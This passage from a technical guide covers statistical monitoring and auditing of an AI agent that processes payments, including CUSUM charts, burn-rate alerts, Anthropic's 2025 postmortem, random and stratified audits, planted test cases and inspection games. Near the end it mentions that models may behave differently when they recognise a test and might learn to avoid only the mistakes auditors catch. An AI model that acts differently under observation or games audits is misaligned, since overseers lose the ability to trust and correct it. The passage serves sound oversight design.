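If each of the company's million daily steps fails independently with a probability of 2%, the daily count of 20,000 has a standard deviation (a measure of how far it typically strays from its average) of

√(1,000,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 140

A day with 21,000 failures, 5% more than usual, would be seven standard deviations above the average, which is almost certainly not chance.

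Real counts vary more than this because failures often share a cause. If failures came in batches of ten, such as when one bad document makes ten steps fail, the standard deviation would be about 450, and 1,000 extra failures would be much less unusual. The work also changes over the week. The company should therefore estimate normal variation from its own log, comparing each day with the same weekday in other weeks.

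The failure rate should count failures on the first attempt. Retries fix most malformed outputs, so the share of steps that eventually succeed may barely change even when first attempts fail much more often.

A total can also hide a fault that affects only one group. Suppose a customer with 1,000 steps a day changes its invoice layout, and its failure rate rises from 2% to 20%. That adds 180 failures a day, which is little more than one standard deviation of the company's total but about 40 standard deviations of that customer's count. The company should therefore keep separate counts for each model, schema, tool and customer.

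Small groups have noisier counts, though. A tool with 10,000 calls a day has about 200 failures, with a standard deviation of 14, so a 5% rise of 10 failures would be undetectable on any single day.

### Detecting small rises with CUSUM

The cumulative sum method, or CUSUM, adds up small daily excesses until the total is too large to be chance. The statistician E. S. Page published it in 1954. If x is the number of failures on day t and μ is the normal daily number, the running sum is

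S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + x − μ − K)

The sum starts at zero, and the alarm goes off when it exceeds the limit H. Subtracting the allowance K each day keeps ordinary variation from building up. Keeping the sum from falling below zero prevents a run of good days from offsetting a later rise.

*To Compare Time-Weighted Graphs to Evaluate the Inclination of the Acetabular Component*, a study of hip replacements, sets K at half the rise that the chart should detect. It gives four to five standard deviations as the usual choice for H. For the tool with 200 failures a day, the company might choose K = 7 and H = 70. In the invented series below, the underlying average rises to 220 on day 4.

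| Day | Failures | Failures minus 207 | Running sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 195 | −12 | 0 |
| 2 | 212 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 190 | −17 | 0 |
| 4 | 221 | 14 | 14 |
| 5 | 209 | 2 | 16 |
| 6 | 228 | 21 | 37 |
| 7 | 216 | 9 | 46 |
| 8 | 225 | 18 | 64 |
| 9 | 219 | 12 | 76 (alarm) |

No day in the series was more than two standard deviations above normal, so an alarm set at three would have missed the rise. If the daily counts are independent and follow a bell curve, a stable tool will trigger a false alarm about once every 930 days at these settings. With 500 such charts, the company would still get a false alarm about every two days.

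Regular patterns in the counts can also cause false alarms. *Evaluating and implementing temporal, spatial, and spatio-temporal methods for outbreak detection* used a statistical model to remove systematic trends from disease data, then applied CUSUM to what remained. The chart signalled often when the model used 12 weeks of history and rarely when it used four, and the researchers settled on eight.

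CUSUM detects changes slowly when events are rare. *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring* describes charts that track low Apgar scores, a quick measure of a newborn's condition. In a group where 0.6% of babies had low scores, a chart designed to detect a 50% increase in the odds took 710 births on average to do so, and it raised a false alarm about every 1,730 births. The example company finds a harmful case every 12.5 days. If it charted those cases with the same settings, the chart would take about 50 days to detect a 50% increase and would raise a false alarm about every 130 days. CUSUM is therefore much better suited to tracking format failures than harmful cases.

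### Burn-rate alerts

A chart that updates once a day is too slow to catch a sudden server fault. Google's *Alerting on SLOs*, a chapter of its reliability workbook, describes a faster method. A service has a target, such as 99.9% success over 30 days, which leaves an error budget of 0.1%. The burn rate is the current error rate divided by the budgeted rate. At a burn rate of 1, the budget lasts 30 days. A complete outage has a burn rate of 1,000 and exhausts the budget in 43 minutes.

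Google recommends paging an engineer when a service uses a noticeable part of its monthly error budget within hours, and opening a ticket for the next working day when it uses the budget more slowly. The error rate must also exceed the threshold over a second, shorter window, so that the alert stops soon after the problem does. The next table applies Google's settings to the example company, assuming it allows 3% of outputs to be malformed.

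| Budget used | Main window | Short window | Burn rate | Malformed share that triggers it | Response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 1 hour | 5 minutes | 14.4 | 43% | Page |
| 5% | 6 hours | 30 minutes | 6 | 18% | Page |
| 10% | 1 day | 2 hours | 3 | 9% | Ticket |
| 10% | 3 days | 6 hours | 1 | 3% | Ticket |

These settings suit tight targets better than loose ones. If a server fault made 30% of the company's outputs malformed, the one-hour alert would never go off, and the six-hour alert would take about three and a half hours to do so. With a budget above 7%, the one-hour alert could not go off even if every output failed. The company should lower the one-hour alert's burn rate to about 5, so that it would go off 28 minutes into the 30% fault.

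Burn rates are also unreliable for customers with little traffic. In Google's example, a single failure at a service that receives ten requests an hour uses 13.9% of the monthly budget. Google suggests grouping related small services, but warns that the group's total may hide the complete failure of one service.

### Three faults at Anthropic

Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) explains how three separate faults on the company's servers made Claude's replies worse in August and September 2025.

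| Fault | Began | Effect | First fix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Routing error | August 5 | Sent 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers, rising to 16% at its worst | September 4 |
| Server misconfiguration | August 25 | Put Thai or Chinese characters in English replies and syntax errors in code | September 2 |
| Compiler bug | August 25–26 | Sometimes removed the most probable token from consideration | September 4 |

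The misconfigured servers were giving high probabilities to tokens that should have been rare, which shows that a strange output can be a sign of a broken system. If a payment memo switched to Chinese, someone reading only that case might suspect a hidden instruction in the invoice, but the same problem across unrelated customers would suggest a fault in the servers.

Users noticed the faults before Anthropic's tests detected them. Willison (2025) quotes the company's explanation that its evaluations missed the problem partly because Claude "often recovers well from isolated mistakes." Format retries can hide a fault in the same way. InfoQ reports that the three faults produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so the complaints didn't point to a single cause. Complaints increased sharply on August 29, but engineers didn't immediately connect them to a routine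 change in how the company distributed traffic. Privacy rules also limited which conversations they could read. According to the company's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), detailed user reports helped isolate the bugs.

Anthropic has since added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process and said it would run quality evaluations continuously on production systems.

Failure counts might have revealed the faults sooner, depending on how the company grouped them. Suppose the example company had the same routing error, and misrouted steps failed the format check 4% of the time instead of 2%. If 0.8% of steps were misrouted, there would be 160 extra failures a day, which would be hardly noticeable in a total of 20,000. If 16% were misrouted, the 3,200 extra failures would be obvious. But if the log recorded which servers handled each step, even the smaller fault would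 stand out on the first day, because the affected servers would have 320 failures instead of 160. Anthropic's routing also tended to send follow-up requests to the same wrong server, so a retry might have run into the same fault.

Changes to Claude Code and related products caused a similar series of problems in March and April 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that neither internal use nor evaluations reproduced the problems at first. One cause was a new line in the system prompt (the standing instructions to the model) that limited text between tool calls to 25 words. Several weeks of testing had found no harm from it, but when Anthropic later ran a broader set of evaluations, one showed a 3% drop in performance. Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations for every change to that prompt.

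### Responding to a rate alarm

A rate alarm should usually go to an engineer rather than to the people who review individual outputs, because it concerns the system, which reviewers can't fix by reading more cases.

| Where failures rose | Who should receive the alarm | What to do first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Across many tools and customers | The engineer on call for the software around the model | Check for server faults and recent changes |
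| One model | The engineer responsible for choosing models | Compare it with the previous version |
| One schema or tool | Its owner | Undo the latest change |
| One customer's or sender's documents | The reviewer, with an engineer's help | Hold payments and read some examples |

The owner should also investigate a sudden fall in the failure rate. If it drops from 2% to almost zero overnight, the model may have improved, or the format check may have stopped running.

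The program should stop resampling altogether if retries stop working. Earlier calculations assumed that 80% of the company's first retries succeed. The company makes about 140 first retries in ten minutes, so chance moves the success rate by only about three percentage points. A fall below 50% is therefore a clear sign of a fault, and further retries would mostly add load to a broken system.

The program should also stop if the text looks corrupted, even if many retries pass. A server that corrupts characters at random can produce an amount that is wrong but still valid, and resampling may keep that amount because it accepts the first output that passes the check. The program should hold irreversible steps from the affected system, even well-formed ones, until an engineer finds the cause. Reversible work can move to another model in the meantime.

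*Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) lists similar responses to a monitoring alarm, including switching to a fallback, requesting human review and suspending a feature.

### Random audits and the rule of three

Failure rates reveal little about harmful steps that are well formed. To look for those, people have to read outputs they have no reason to suspect.

Suppose auditors read n outputs at random and find nothing harmful. If a share q of all outputs is harmful, the chance of that result is (1 − q)^n. The largest q that is still reasonably compatible with it, at 95% confidence, makes that chance 5%:

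(1 − q)^n = 0.05

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives

n × ln(1 − q) = −3.0

When q is small, ln(1 − q) is almost exactly −q, so q is about 3 / n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who reported no complications and said it works for samples of more than 30.

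If auditors find no harmful outputs in a sample of 3,000, the company can be 95% confident that the harmful share is below about 1 in 1,000. At three minutes each, those audits take 150 hours and cost $7,500.

To show that fewer than 1 in 200,000 malformed outputs are harmful, the company would need to audit 600,000 and find no harmful ones. That means auditing every malformed output for 30 days, which would cost $1.5 million. The effort would probably still fail. If the true rate is 1 in 200,000, the sample will contain three harmful outputs on average, and even a perfect auditor would find none only 5% of the time.

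Random audits are much better at finding common mistakes in the rule itself. Suppose the program repairs 5,800 outputs a day and accidentally changes the contents of 1% of them. Reading 300 repaired outputs costs $750 and gives a 95% chance of finding at least one of these mistakes.

The company should not treat the upper bound as its best estimate. If it used the bound of 1 in 1,000 from 3,000 clean audits to calculate the cost threshold, human review would seem worthwhile for any malformed output that could cause a loss above $2,500, instead of $500,000. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using 95% bounds to be conservative can backfire in later decisions, and recommends combining the data with what people already know. If the company's existing evidence is worth about as much as one harmful case in 200,000 audits, then 3,000 clean audits lower its estimate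 only to 1 in 203,000. The audits were still useful, but they provide very little evidence about such a rare event.

### Stratified sampling

A simple random sample would contain few of the outputs the company most wants to check. Of 1,000 audited outputs, about 980 would have passed on the first attempt, 14 would have been resampled and six would have been repaired. Stratified sampling divides the outputs into groups, or strata, and takes a chosen number from each.

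Suppose the company audits 1,000 outputs for serious errors, such as a wrong amount, with these invented results.

| Stratum | Share of all outputs | Audited | Serious errors | Error rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Passed on the first attempt | 98% | 400 | 4 | 1% |
| Resampled | 1.42% | 300 | 9 | 3% |
| Repaired | 0.58% | 300 | 3 | 1% |

The auditors found 16 errors in 1,000 outputs, but 1.6% is not a fair estimate of the overall error rate because the sample contains far too many resampled outputs. The company has to weight each stratum's rate by its share of all outputs:

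0.98 × 1% + 0.0142 × 3% + 0.0058 × 1% = 1.03%

The separate rates are at least as useful as the total. Here, resampled outputs have three times as many errors as those that passed on the first try, which may mean that the model changes correct fields when it retries. With so few errors, the difference could be due to chance, so the company should audit a few hundred more outputs before changing its retry rule.

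The audit can divide the strata further by context. Steps where the agent has read outside text and can move money have a base rate of harm of 1 in 20,000, so auditing one of them is 50 times as likely to find harm as auditing an average step. But oversampling them leaves fewer audits for other steps. If only 100 of the 1,000 audits cover the 80% of steps that have neither feature, finding no errors in those 100 is still compatible with an error rate of up to 3%.

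### Planted cases as a measurement

Clean audits are weaker evidence if the auditors miss some harmful cases. If they catch a share d of those cases, n audits are equivalent to n × d perfect ones, and the upper bound on the harmful share becomes 3 / (n × d). If they catch 70%, as in the earlier example of 50 planted cases, 3,000 clean audits show that the harmful share is below about 1 in 700, instead of 1 in 1,000. At 55%, the low end of that estimate, the bound is 1 in 550.

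The rule of three applies to planted cases too. If auditors catch all 50, their miss rate could still be as high as 6%.

The company has to plant some cases before automated review to measure the detection rate of the whole process. If the automated reviewer flags 80% of the planted cases and people catch 70% of those, the whole process catches 56%. Planting cases only in the human queue would leave out the 20% that the automated reviewer misses. Planted payments should go to accounts the company controls, so that a missed one does no damage.

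Engineers use artificial traffic to test services with few real users, but Google warns that successful artificial requests can hide failures that affect only real ones. Planted cases carry the same risk, so a company that uses them should keep them out of its failure rates and verdict totals.

### Whether audits deter harm

Audits might also prevent harm if the people or systems that could cause it know about the audits and have something to lose. Game theorists study this with inspection games. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir's *Inspection games* (2002) traces the subject to arms control work in the 1960s and surveys its later use in auditing, insurance and environmental surveillance.

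*Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) describes a simple version of the game in which someone gains g by breaking a rule and loses a penalty P if an inspector checks. Breaking the rule stops being worthwhile when the chance of inspection exceeds g / P. For example, if a supplier could gain $1,000 by padding an invoice but would lose $20,000 of future business if caught, auditing just over 5% of invoices would make padding unprofitable. If auditors recognise only 70% of the padded invoices they check, the company would have to audit a little over 7%.

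The supplier must not be able to predict which invoices the company will audit. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) analyses an inspector who has a limited number of inspections, which the other side can count. If the inspector can commit to the right random strategy, the other side obeys the rules as long as inspections remain. A company with a monthly quota should therefore avoid using it up early. The simplest method is to select each output for audit independently at random, after the step has finished.

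Deterrence works only on a party that responds to the risk, so it can't reduce server faults or honest mistakes. It may also fail against a thief who uses a throwaway email address and has almost nothing to lose. If the address cost $10 and the thief could steal $9,000, deterrence would require an audit rate of at least g / P = 900, but the rate can't exceed 1.

It is much less clear whether AI models respond to audits. A payments model may have no memory of earlier audits, and it has no future business to lose, so it is hard to say what the penalty would be. Some experiments have found that models behave differently when they appear to recognise a test, which suggests that a notice about audits could affect them. But the inspection game assumes that the inspected party compares gains with risks, and a model might react to the wording of the notice and behave the same whether the stated audit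 rate was 1% or 50%. Training on audit results could change later versions of the model, but that would not be deterrence, and it might teach a model to avoid only the mistakes that auditors notice.

The company could test this on its own agents by running the same harmless tasks with no notice, with a notice of 1% audits and with a notice of 50% audits, then comparing how often the agent skips a required check. Reliably detecting a fall in the skip rate from 2% to 1% would take about 2,300 runs in each group. Even a clear effect on skipped checks might not carry over to more serious behaviour. Until it has better evidence, the company should choose its audit rate based on what the audits can find, and leave its estimates of harm unchanged.

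### When to revise the rule

The rule depends on measured rates, which can change even when the company changes nothing. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, monitored 189 endpoints, the addresses through which providers offer their models. They sent each one the letter "x" every hour for more than four months and compared the probabilities it returned for the first token of the reply. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Nearly all involved models with openly available weights, and none were on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. When the researchers asked about some of the earlier cases, two providers said they could not share details, and one added that it makes changes regularly.

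Checking one endpoint this way costs about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, so the company could easily run the test alongside its failure counts. The test works only if the provider returns token probabilities, as 23% of the reachable endpoints on one large gateway did. It also can't distinguish a new model from a change in hardware.

| Sign | What to measure again |
| --- | --- |
| New model release, or a suspected unannounced change | Failure rate, causes and retry success |
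| Changed schema or prompt | The same, for the tasks that use it |
| New tool, permission or source of outside text | Base rate and possible losses |
| Shift in verdicts | Likelihood ratios of the warning signals |
| Harmful output in a random audit | The condition in the decision table that let it through |
| Fewer planted cases caught | Reviewers' workload and the information they receive |

Xie notes that guarantees calibrated before such a change may need to be suspended and rebuilt. The same applies to the likelihood ratios in the example company's decision table. A mismatched payee might have a ratio of 30 under the old model but only 5 under a new one that often confuses similar company names.

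A gradual rollout gives the company time to measure a new model before switching all its work to it. If the company sends 1% of its work to the new model, it gets 10,000 steps and about 200 malformed outputs a day, enough to estimate a 2% failure rate to within about 0.3 percentage points. Likelihood ratios take longer to estimate because they require harmful cases, so the company should lower its threshold for automated review in the meantime.

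Reviewers' verdicts can shift even when the failure rate is steady. Suppose reviewers read 140 cases a week and usually judge 14 of them to be failed attempts to cause harm. That number typically varies by about 3.5 by chance, so a week with 28 would be a strong sign that something has changed. Someone may be testing the company's defences, and the base rate for those senders or tasks may already be out of date.
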